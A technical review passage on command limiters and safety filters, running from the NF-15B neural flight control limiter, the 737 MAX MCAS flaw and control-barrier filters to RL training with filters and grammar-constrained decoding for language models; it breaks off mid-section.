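The outer range limit covers slow changes. If the raw output in the example rises by only 1 per step, the window moves with it and the clamp never acts. Napolitano and colleagues point out that without a range limit, the command could grow forever. A range limit of 40 would stop it after about 40 steps.

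The limiter also restricted the pilot, who could not pull the stick back faster than the drift rate allowed. Larson and colleagues considered this a reasonable compromise because normal manoeuvres were still possible.

For an earlier design, Napolitano and colleagues considered monitoring 36 signals, including the networks' outputs, the sums of their weights, and the errors in the aircraft's rotation rates. None was redundant in simulation. One simulated failure showed up in the network output but not in the sum of the weights, and another showed up in the sum but not in the output. The team still cut the list to three rotation-rate errors and three network outputs to make the scheme easier to validate. Monitoring fewer signals can delay detection. Tighter settings can make up for the delay, but they cause more false alarms.

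### Why it needed three regions

The limiter needed more than one drift rate over the flight. Before any simulated damage, the networks had little to correct and their commands were very small, so NASA wanted a tight limit. When a stabilator locked, the networks had to change their commands quickly. Once the aircraft had settled, they had to hold a large correction without triggering a disengagement. The limiter therefore had three regions: initial, transition (which lasted 3 seconds) and final.

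Larson and colleagues list the settings for each direction of rotation. The networks' commands are angular accelerations, in degrees per second squared. For pitch, w was 52, the range limit was 300 and the persistence limit was 0.1 seconds. The drift rate started at 1 per second. With a stabilator locked at its normal position, the drift rate rose to 50 per second during the transition and 90 afterwards. With the initial settings, a hardover that starts from zero reaches at most 52.1, about 17% of the range limit, before the networks disengage.

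A higher drift rate gives less protection against a steady climb. In the initial region, a pitch command that stays within the drift rate needs at least 300 seconds to climb from zero to the range limit. In the final region, it can get there in about 3.3 seconds without triggering the clamp or the persistence counter, so only the outer limit would stop it.

NASA could schedule the regions because the flight computer created the failures, so the limiter had access to their timing, type and size. The engineers set different drift rates for different failures. The limiter's settings therefore depended on the nature and extent of the failure, although Bomben and colleagues describe the networks as needing no such information. The limiter would not have this information after real damage, so an operational version would need some way to detect the failure or a single compromise setting.

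### The simulated hardover tests

Larson and colleagues tested the limiter in a simulator that modelled the loads on the airframe. The manoeuvres were full rolls, turns at 4 g and roll reversals at 3 g. In each run, the software inserted one hardover, 0.5 seconds later in the manoeuvre than in the previous run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. The timing matters because the same fault can strain the airframe more in the middle of a hard turn than in level flight.

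A test condition passed if no load exceeded 80% of the design limit load, the highest load the structure is designed to meet in service. The other 20% allowed for errors in the load model and uncertainty about the networks. If a condition failed and further analysis suggested that the scripted stick movements had contributed to the high loads, the team reran the simulation with recorded inputs from a human pilot. They flew the condition if the loads then stayed within 80% of the limit, and did not fly any other condition that failed.

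The table shows two simulated hardovers that started from level flight.

| Simulated damage | Limiter | Peak vertical acceleration | Peak sideways acceleration | Forward fuselage load, % of design limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered canard response | Off | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200 |
| Altered canard response | On | 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80 |
| Locked stabilator | Off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g | Over 150 |
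| Locked stabilator | On | 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80 |

With the limiter on, the vertical acceleration rose about 1.5 g above that of level flight, within the pilot's limit of 2 g.

In a few cases the limiter disengaged the networks when it should not have, either within a few time steps of engagement or during the manoeuvre. This happened with the most severe simulated damage, usually because of the pitch limit. The team resolved these cases by replacing the scripted stick movements with recordings of a pilot's, because a pilot could compensate for the aircraft's reduced stability. This was a fair correction to the test, but it means the limiter's false-alarm rate depends on who is flying and how.

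The hardovers tested the moving window and the persistence counter, the parts of the limiter designed for sudden faults. They provide much less evidence about how the limiter handles a command that climbs just slowly enough to stay inside the window.

### What happened in flight

Bomben and colleagues report that in the 2006 flights, the limiter never disengaged the networks needlessly during normal flying, though it did disengage them a few times during aggressive flying. Pilots also disengaged them deliberately during turns, rolls and roll reversals, which caused only mild jolts. Loads were mostly below 70% of the design limit, with a few peaks of up to 84% on the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll.

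The flight manoeuvres that Bomben and colleagues list do not include hardovers, so the figures of 2.3 g and 2.5 g come from simulation. The evidence for the simulator's accuracy is fairly good, but not in every case. When Larson and colleagues fed it a pilot's recorded inputs from a flight with a locked stabilator, the simulated motion closely matched the real motion. But Bomben and colleagues found that the canard failures were less severe in flight than the simulator had predicted, and the team had to adjust limits in the load model after comparing it with measured loads. The predictions with the limiter on are probably more reliable than those with it off, because 2.5 g is within the range of the test flights and 11 g is far outside it.

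### Change that builds up inside a network

An output limiter can pass every command while the network behind it slowly changes. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports that the networks' weights did not always settle during later flights, especially with severe simulated damage. In one test, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency, then repeated this without resetting the network. The weights kept changing, and one reached its lower limit of −0.5. The changes made the controls respond more strongly to errors, which reduced the margin against instability at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that continued growth could eventually have caused harmful interaction with the aircraft's structural vibrations.

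The limit of −0.5 is in effect a cumulative limit on learning. Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* why the 2006 version needed such limits. One of the network's inputs was closely related to the error signal that drove its learning, so that input's weight tended to grow in only one direction. Delays of about 0.05 seconds between computers added errors that the network could not remove. The weight kept growing until the aircraft's response oscillated, and the oscillation produced more errors and faster growth.

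The redesigned network used different inputs and added weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step:

new weight = K × old weight + latest change

with K between 0 and 1. If the latest change is always 0.01, a weight that starts at zero reaches 10 after 1,000 steps without decay. With K = 0.99, it never exceeds 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. The ceiling rises in proportion to the size of the changes, so decay is no substitute for a fixed limit on the weight.

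Pilots rated how well they could hold a precise formation position with a locked stabilator, on a scale where lower numbers are better. The average was 4 without a network, 5 with the 2006 version and 3 with the redesigned one. There were few ratings, and the redesign changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to weight decay alone. Still, the ratings show that the 2006 network could make the aircraft harder to fly even with the limiter in place.

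### Repeated activations on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was conventional software with no neural network. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the main surface of the tail. Two aircraft crashed after false sensor readings activated it. Lion Air Flight 610 hit the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from Australia's accident investigators. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019.

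The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes the flaw in its final review of the aircraft. Each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of the stabilizer's current position. If the pilot used the electric trim switch to move the stabilizer back, releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the false reading continued, MCAS commanded another nose-down movement five seconds later. This could happen after every use of the switch, however brief. Several activations could move the stabilizer so far that the crew could no longer counter it with the elevators, the smaller surfaces that the control column moves.

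The design limited each activation but had no effective limit on their total. Suppose each activation moves the stabilizer by 1 unit and the pilot then moves it back by 0.4. After five rounds, the stabilizer is 3 units from where it started. If the pilot moves it back by the full unit each time, the total never exceeds 1 unit. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would fully correct the stabilizer in this way after each activation. Boeing therefore considered several false activations no worse than one, according to an observation from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators and NASA experts, quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019).

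Boeing changed the software so that MCAS can activate only once when the sensors detect a high angle of attack, and can activate again only after the angle has returned to a low value. The new software also compares two sensors and stops moving the stabilizer before the elevators run out of the travel the pilot needs to control the aircraft's pitch. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the new software mandatory.

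The floating limiter on the NF-15B also has a counter that resets. A faulty command could reach the edge of the window and move back just before the persistence limit any number of times. But the limiter's outer range limit stays fixed when the counter resets, so repeating this cannot take the command beyond it. The original MCAS had no equivalent limit that preserved the pilot's control.

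## When does limiting a command keep the controlled system safe?

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². A clamp keeps the network's acceleration command between −5 and 5 m/s². Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the vehicle is only 30 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s even with the strongest permitted braking.

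The clamp limits the command, but the requirement limits the vehicle's position, which makes it a state limit. To enforce a state limit, an engineer has to work out the states from which a permitted command can still prevent a violation.

### The safe set

Let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed towards it. The state limit is d ≥ 0. The vehicle can stop in time only if d is at least v²/10, so define

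h = d − v²/10

The value h is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. The safe set contains every state in which h is zero or more. At 20 m/s, h is 5 metres when the wall is 45 metres away and −10 metres when it is 30 metres away. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the state limit because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set.

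A set is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. Under full braking, the distance falls at a rate of v and the speed falls at 5 m/s², so

rate of change of h = −v + (v/5) × 5 = 0

The leftover distance stays constant until the vehicle stops, so the safe set is forward invariant under full braking. With braking of only 2.5 m/s², h would shrink at a rate of v/2. For sets with a smooth boundary, Nagumo's theorem lets the engineer check only that h isn't falling at the boundary, where h = 0.

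The safe set depends on the commands available. If the brakes could slow the vehicle at only 2.5 m/s², it would need 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and many states that are now safe would be unsafe.

Few systems have a safe set with such a simple formula. As an alternative, Hobbs and colleagues describe simulating the fallback controller from the current state. If the simulated path stays within every state limit and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill, the current state is safe too. This requires more computing while the system runs, and the prediction tends to become less accurate the further ahead it extends.

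### Switching to a fallback

A safety filter is a limiter that uses the system's current state and a model of its motion to decide which commands to allow. One common design, the Simplex architecture, switches between two controllers:

u = the network's command, if it leads to a state in the safe set
u = the fallback's command, otherwise

Suppose the vehicle's software updates every 0.1 seconds, and the network commands a steady 20 m/s at 40.5 metres from the wall. The current state is safe, with h = 0.5, but 0.1 seconds later the vehicle would be 38.5 metres away and unable to stop in time. The filter must therefore check the next state as well as the current one. It rejects the command and brakes at 5 m/s², which keeps h at 0.5.

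The fallback doesn't have to work every time. If it plans a new escape route at each step and fails to find one, the system can follow the last route that passed the check.

Auto GCAS, an F-16 system that prevents collisions with the ground, works this way with a human pilot in place of the network. It continually predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and takes over when that path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

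A filter that intervenes too early interferes with normal operation. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery starting less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not count as a nuisance. One pilot said that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false activation.

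If the filter returns control as soon as the network's command passes the check, the two controllers may also alternate rapidly, which wears out equipment and is unpleasant for passengers. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

### The control-barrier filter

A control-barrier filter changes the network's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system in the safe set. It solves this problem at every step:

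minimise |u − u_network|² subject to (rate of change of h) ≥ −k × h

Here k is a positive constant. While h is large, it can fall quickly, but at h = 0 it cannot fall at all. In continuous time, h therefore never drops below zero.

For the vehicle, with u as its acceleration, the rate of change of h is −v − (v/5)u. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ 5 × (k × h/v − 1)

The filter sends the lower of the network's command and this bound, so it is in effect a clamp whose upper limit changes with the state. The bound is never below −5 as long as h is zero or more, so the brakes can always meet it.

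The table compares the three limiters for a vehicle at 20 m/s whose network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². It uses k = 1 per second and a Simplex update every 0.1 seconds.

| Distance to wall | h | Clamp sends | Simplex sends | Barrier filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 m | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 41 m | 1 | 1 | −5 | −4.75 |
| 30 m | −10 | 1 | −5, too late | Needs −7.5, which the brakes can't deliver |

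The barrier filter brakes earlier and more gradually, while Simplex doesn't override the network until the last moment and then brakes fully. A smaller k makes the barrier filter brake earlier. With k = 0.5, it would already command −2.5 at 60 metres.

The choice of h matters. If an engineer used h = d, the distance alone, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't contain the command, so the filter would have nothing to adjust.

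### How clamping can undo a guarantee

Suppose someone adds a clamp after the safety filter, limiting braking to 3 m/s² for the passengers' comfort. The Simplex filter still commands 5 m/s² only when the vehicle is about 40 metres from the wall. The vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s. To prevent the collision, the filter would have to use the weaker braking in its calculation, h = d − v²/6, and start braking at about 67 metres. A clamp before the filter doesn't cause this problem, because the filter checks the command after the clamp has changed it.

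A rate limit after the filter has a similar effect. If braking can build up by only 10 m/s² per second, it takes half a second to reach full strength, and the stopping distance grows from 40 to about 45 metres.

Clamping can also interfere with a controller that has a memory. Many controllers add up past errors so that they can correct a persistent one. Take a cruise control with a target of 20 m/s and the rule

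u = 0.5 × error + 0.1 × (running total of error over time)

and a clamp that limits acceleration to 2 m/s². On a steep hill, the vehicle is stuck at 15 m/s for 60 seconds. The running total reaches 5 × 60 = 300, so the raw output is 2.5 + 30 = 32.5 m/s², and the clamp sends 2. When the road levels out, the vehicle speeds up and passes 20 m/s, but the total is still about 306. The controller needs another 12.6 seconds above the target speed before its raw output falls to 2. By then the vehicle is doing about 45 m/s, even though every command was within the limit.

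This fault is called integral windup. The usual remedy is to stop adding up errors while the clamp is active, which in this example would cut the overshoot from about 25 m/s to 0.7 m/s. The NF-15B's limiter did something similar when it signalled its networks to stop learning. A network that receives a running total as an input, or that carries information from one step to the next, could develop the same fault.

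A third problem arises in systems that are unstable, meaning they drift away from their target unless something corrects them. A simple example is

x′ = x + u

where x′ is the rate of change of x and the target is x = 0. Without limits, the controller u = −2x gives x′ = −x, which brings the system back from any starting point. Now clamp u to between −1 and 1. From x = 0.9, the controller sends −1 and x slowly falls. From x = 1.1, it also sends −1, but x′ is 0.1 and x grows, reaching about 15.8 after 5 seconds. Above 1, no permitted command can make x fall.

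The safe set is therefore −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the clamp determines its size. Tightening the limits to ±0.5 halves the safe set, even though it may look more cautious.

### Flight tests on the X-62 VISTA

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. Five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024 covered 14 test points. A human pilot, not a neural network, supplied the commands and deliberately tried to break the limits.

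One limit applied to the load factor, the number of g the pilot feels, which had to stay between 0.2 and 4. For this limit, the engineers used a clamp. Their model of the load factor N was

N′ = (u − N) / τ

where u is the commanded load factor and τ is a constant that describes the aircraft's delay. N always moves towards u and never past it. If N is at 4 and the clamp keeps u at or below 4, N′ can't be positive. The permitted range is therefore forward invariant under any clamped command, and the command limit enforces the state limit.

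Clamping the load factor command is not enough to keep an aircraft below an altitude ceiling, because the command affects altitude only indirectly. The load factor changes the pitch angle, which determines how fast the aircraft climbs. An aircraft climbing at 10 degrees and 200 m/s would take about 4.5 seconds to level off, even if the load factor dropped immediately to 0.2, the lowest value permitted. It would gain another 78 metres in that time, so if it started 50 metres below its ceiling, it would exceed the ceiling under any permitted command.

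For altitude and for geofences (the borders of a permitted area), Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest margin h along that path. It then mixes the two commands:

u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how sharply the filter takes over. Far from the limits, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies freely. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Unlike a standard control-barrier filter, this method doesn't need to solve an optimisation at each step or use the slopes of h, which take a lot of computation for an aircraft. If both commands are within their limits, the mixture is too, so it needs no clamp afterwards.

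The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it didn't cross a geofence. The measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, although the commanded value never did. The real aircraft's response is more complicated than the equation for N assumes. Singletary and colleagues suggest either leaving a margin in the clamp or treating the load factor as a state limit with a better model.

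When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted back and forth. The filter also began to act quite far from the floor. Guardrails did not control or limit airspeed, and some tests involved rapid losses of speed.

The tests are good evidence that the method can work on a full-size aircraft even when the pilot is trying to defeat it. They are weaker evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the 14 test points had been independent random trials, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19% at the 95% confidence level. A network might also produce faster or stranger commands than a pilot does. The guarantee covers commands from any source, but only if the model is right.

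### Training with a filter

A network can learn with or without the filter that will later limit its commands. In reinforcement learning, the software being trained is called an agent, and its score is called the reward. Using the filter during training prevents crashes, but it also hides the consequences of bad commands from the agent, so the agent may come to depend on the filter.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested them with the filter on and off. They concluded that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter. The table shows the average success rates for one learning algorithm and one Simplex filter. In half the cases, the agent lost some reward whenever the filter intervened.

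| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The small drop in the fifth row is weak evidence that those agents didn't depend on the filter, because they did poorly even with it. Within the same row, some agents became dependent on the filter and others didn't, though only the random numbers used in training differed. When the filter was off, the most reliable agents overall were those that had trained without one and lost reward for breaking a limit.

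A large enough penalty can preserve performance, though not safety. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with this reward:

reward = tracking score − α × |proposed command − filtered command|²

The highest possible total score was 250. With α = 0.1, agents averaged 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it. With α = 10, they averaged 210.7 with or without it. But every group of agents broke the limits without the filter, even with α = 100.

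Training with the filter clearly helped as long as the filter stayed on. Agents trained this way broke limits in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% for agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. The agents trained with neither scored 222.1 without the filter and 200.2 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added it after training. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the agents needed fewer steps.

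Adding a filter only after training can be worse than this. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had simulated four-legged robots compete to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Adding a filter to already trained agents raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points. In a second version, with an attacker and a defender, the filter cut one method's win rate from 68% to 46% and made it no safer. Agents trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe moves, which the filter kept interrupting. Agents trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games in the first version and avoided violations in 90%. The filter was a trained network, so it offered no strict guarantee of safety.

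How much a filter hurts performance also depends on how it intervenes. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes a filter that slows a robot down without taking it off its planned path. Robots succeeded at about 80% of their tasks with or without this filter, although they had trained without it. They broke a limit in every run without the filter and in no run with it.

In theory, an agent that learns to do as well as possible with the filter, and keeps it in use, does as well as any safe agent could. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which blocks every command that leads out of the largest possible safe set and changes no others. A perfect filter doesn't change the best safe behaviour, so the agent can still learn it. The filter turns anything else the agent proposes into some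 safe behaviour, which can't score higher than the best one. The proof requires the same filter in training and in use, a system whose behaviour doesn't change over time, and a safe starting state. It doesn't cover removing the filter or using an imperfect one.

Some researchers aim to remove the safety filter after training. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a humanoid robot with a control-barrier filter and a reward for proposing safe commands, then switched the filter off. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. Removing the filter saves computing on the robot and avoids having to run the filter on noisy sensor readings. But the result is a soft constraint, because nothing stops an unsafe command in a situation that training didn't cover.

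When the filter overrides the agent, it isn't obvious which command the agent should learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed command, so that the software doesn't attribute the outcome to an action that never happened. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that algorithms that learn only from their own current behaviour must record the proposed command and treat the filter as part of the environment. Recording only the executed command leaves the agent with no direct sign that its proposal was bad. In Hamilton and colleagues' 2D docking task, agents that learned only from executed commands did worse without the filter too.

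### What every guarantee assumes

All these guarantees depend on a model of the system. If a wet road reduces the vehicle's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A filter that waits until 40 metres lets it hit the wall at about 9 m/s. The filter's measurements and timing also have to be good enough. An engineer can allow for errors in all of these by using the worst case of each:

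d ≥ v × delay + v² / (2 × weakest braking) + distance error

The vehicle has to start braking about 68 metres from an obstacle instead of 40 if there is a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking of 4 m/s², a possible distance error of 2 metres and a true speed of up to 21 m/s when the sensor shows 20. It is safe as long as the real values stay within these limits, but it has to keep much further away from obstacles.

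Simulator results can hide this drawback. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that used an exact simulator to predict the results of a robot's actions. The filter raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of controller and test suite, in one case from 65.7% to 91.4%. A real robot has no exact simulator, so the gains would probably be smaller.

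Many aircraft have no reliable model of their behavior outside normal flight, because testing there is too dangerous. In *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, Antonakis and Kraïem propose keeping the aircraft in states where a model trained on flight data still has low uncertainty, so engineers don't have to set each limit by hand. The method has worked in simulation, but it has no theoretical guarantee, and it assumes the model's uncertainty rises whenever its predictions become unreliable.

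Safety depends on how quickly a command takes effect and how often it is updated. At 20 m/s, a one-second wait before emergency braking adds 20 metres to the stopping distance. The software of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had such a wait. Updates matter because the control-barrier condition assumes continuous control, but software holds each command until the next update. Yang and colleagues proved for a simple system that this can let h fall slightly below zero, by an amount that shrinks to zero as updates become more frequent. But more frequent updates leave less time to compute each command. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) notes that Yang and colleagues used only one constraint per filter because solving for several at every training step took too long, and offers a faster method.

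Finally, a safe command has to exist. The vehicle must start inside the safe set, and when there are several limits, one command has to satisfy them all. Suppose a truck is following the vehicle 10 metres behind, also at 20 m/s, and can brake at only 3 m/s². The truck needs about 67 metres to stop, so the vehicle must come to rest at least 57 metres ahead of its current position to avoid being hit. If the wall is 45 metres away, the vehicle can stop before the wall or stay clear of the truck, but not both. Separate filters for the wall and the truck would still each report a safe command. Guardrails handled altitude limits and geofences together because its one backup manoeuvre, the level turn, satisfies both.

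## How are hard limits placed on language models and software agents?

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step the network calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = e^z(t) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

Here z(t) is the score of token t. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Since e^z is never zero, the model can in principle produce any text that can be built from its vocabulary.

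Constrained decoding is a limiter for text. As Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *XGrammar-2*, the software sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity before it applies the softmax. A forbidden token then has a probability of exactly zero, and the softmax rescales the rest:

q(t) = p(t) / α for a permitted token

where α is the total probability that the model gave to all the permitted tokens.

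### From a schema to a token mask

Programs that use a language model's output often expect JSON, a text format for data with named fields. A JSON schema describes which fields and values are valid. Suppose the schema for a cooling plant requires one field, "setpoint", that contains a whole number from 40 to 52. A grammar engine enforces the schema in five steps.

1. The engine translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what. Here the first digit must be 4 or 5. Any digit may follow a 4, but only 0, 1 or 2 may follow a 5.
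2. A parser reads the text so far and keeps track of its place in the grammar.
3. The engine finds every token that would leave the text completable. The resulting list of permitted and forbidden tokens is the mask.
4. The software sets the forbidden scores to minus infinity, applies the softmax and draws a token.
5. The parser moves past the new token, and the process repeats from step 2. The mask permits the token that ends the output only when the text is complete.

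Suppose the model has written a 5 and each digit is one token. For the next token, the model assigns 70% probability to 3, which is forbidden, 20% to 2, 6% to 1 and 2% to 0. The remaining 2% goes to other forbidden tokens. The permitted tokens total 28%, so after rescaling, 2 has 71%, 1 has 21% and 0 has 7%.

A clamp would turn 53 into 52 every time, but the mask sometimes produces 51 or 50. If the model is about to write 900, the mask blocks the 9, and the result depends on how the model divides its remaining probability between 4 and 5. It could be any number from 40 to 52.

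Tokens rarely line up with the units of a grammar. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes database queries and may use only the tables "employees", "employees_public" and "orders". If the model has written "emplo", the engine permits the token "yees", which completes a name, and the token "y", which could still lead to one. It blocks "yer" because no permitted name starts with "employer". A longer token might finish the table name and begin the next word of the query, so the engine must also check that word against the grammar.

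### What the mask guarantees

Every output that ends normally is valid, whatever the network's weights or the prompt, because the text can be completed into a valid output at the start, every permitted token keeps that possible, and the model can end the output only when it is complete. Arjmandi notes that this guarantee requires an exact mask and a score of minus infinity for forbidden tokens. Lowering their scores by a finite amount leaves them with some probability.

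Most software limits output length, and an output cut off after `{"setpoint": 4` is not valid JSON. Arjmandi's engine can avoid this by reserving enough tokens to finish. When the budget runs low, it writes the shortest valid ending itself. In one test, 706 of 1,000 outputs from a small model ended this way, and all 1,000 were valid. But the engine chooses such an ending for its length, so in the cooling example it might add any digit after the 4.

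This remedy works only if the engine controls the whole generation loop. If the engine can only supply masks, outputs can still be cut off. In a test with 1,034 database questions, a 7-billion-parameter model ran out of space on 0.9% of the queries with the mask and 0.2% without it.

An error in the grammar can also leave the model with no permitted token. One of Arjmandi's test databases had a column named "Official_ratings_(millions)", but the grammar didn't allow brackets in column names, so the model could begin the name but not finish it. The engine now checks every name against the grammar before generation starts.

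### Coverage and speed

The most common exception is a schema feature that the engine doesn't support. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 real schemas and tested six engines on them. The table shows results for schemas from the code-sharing site GitHub. The easy ones have 10 to 30 fields and the hard ones 100 to 500. "Valid" is the share of all schemas for which the engine produced a valid output in one attempt.

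| Engine | Accepted, easy | Valid, easy | Accepted, hard | Valid, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |

The open-source engines all ran with the same small model, while OpenAI's ran with an OpenAI model, so the last row isn't directly comparable. OpenAI's engine rejected most schemas but almost always produced valid output for those it accepted. Outlines did badly on hard schemas mainly because it exceeded the 40-second time limit.

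An engine that accepts a schema but enforces only part of it is more dangerous than one that refuses the schema, because the engineer knows about a refusal. Geng and colleagues also ran the official test suite for JSON Schema, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to load a schema in 3 categories but let invalid data through in 38. Guidance failed to load a schema in 25 categories and let invalid data through in 1.

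Arjmandi (2026) compared newer versions on 315 schemas from JSONSchemaBench and found the same trade-off. Guidance now uses llguidance as its core engine.

| Engine | Schemas refused | Valid data blocked | Invalid data permitted | Median time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 79 | 0 | 68 | 28 µs |
| llguidance | 62 | 3 | 0 | 10 µs |
| XGrammar | 0 | 27 | 37 | 10 µs |

Arjmandi developed GRID, and Geng and colleagues published their benchmark through the Guidance project, so neither comparison is fully independent. Still, Arjmandi's own figures include 68 GRID errors, all of which arose because GRID deliberately ignores some limits on values. An engine like this might accept the cooling schema but enforce only that the setpoint is a number, so a separate range check after generation is still worthwhile.

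Enforcing a grammar no longer slows generation much. A vocabulary can contain 150,000 tokens, and checking each one from scratch at every step would be slow, so modern engines store the mask for each parser state and reuse it when the state recurs. With four different grammars in use and 32 requests running at once, GRID added 1.5% to the time per token.

Masking can save time. When the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the name of a required field, the software can insert it without running the model. On one set of schemas, Geng and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance and 15.4 without constraints. Llamacpp and Outlines both took about 30 milliseconds per token, and Outlines needed another 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

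Only someone with access to the model's scores can apply a mask. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that this ruled out models behind online services such as OpenAI's. Several providers now offer constrained decoding, but customers can use only the schema features the provider supports.

### How masking distorts probabilities

A mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, regardless of how likely the model is to write it. Suppose a field may contain only "Sandown" or "Leeds". The model gives the token "San" a probability of 0.9, because it is likely to write "San Francisco", and gives "Leeds" 0.1. After "San", it gives "down" a probability of only 0.01.

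Both first tokens can lead to a valid answer, so the mask permits both. The software draws "San" 90% of the time, and "down" is then the only permitted token, so the output is "Sandown" 90% of the time. Without the mask, the model's probability for "Sandown" is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, compared with 0.1 for "Leeds". If the software instead sampled without the mask and kept only valid answers, about 8% of them (0.009 / 0.109) would be "Sandown".

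*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule. Masking changes the probability of a whole output x from p(x) to

q(x) = p(x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

where each α is the total probability of the permitted tokens at that step. For "Leeds", α is 1 and nothing changes. For "Sandown", the second α is 0.01, so masking multiplies its probability by 100. The method favours outputs that begin in a way the model finds likely and continue in a way it finds very unlikely.

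The effect doesn't require the model to have a strong preference. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The grammar accepts all 16 strings that start with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. Masking produces 00000 half the time, when the correct share is 1 in 17.

According to *AdapTrack* (2025), if a model is twice as likely to produce one valid output as another, an undistorted method of constraining it should preserve that ratio. Discarding invalid outputs and trying again does this exactly. It would take about nine attempts on average in the "Sandown" example, but a million if only one output in a million is valid.

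Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims for the same result with fewer wasted attempts. The correct weight for each token is

p(t) × (probability that a valid output follows t)

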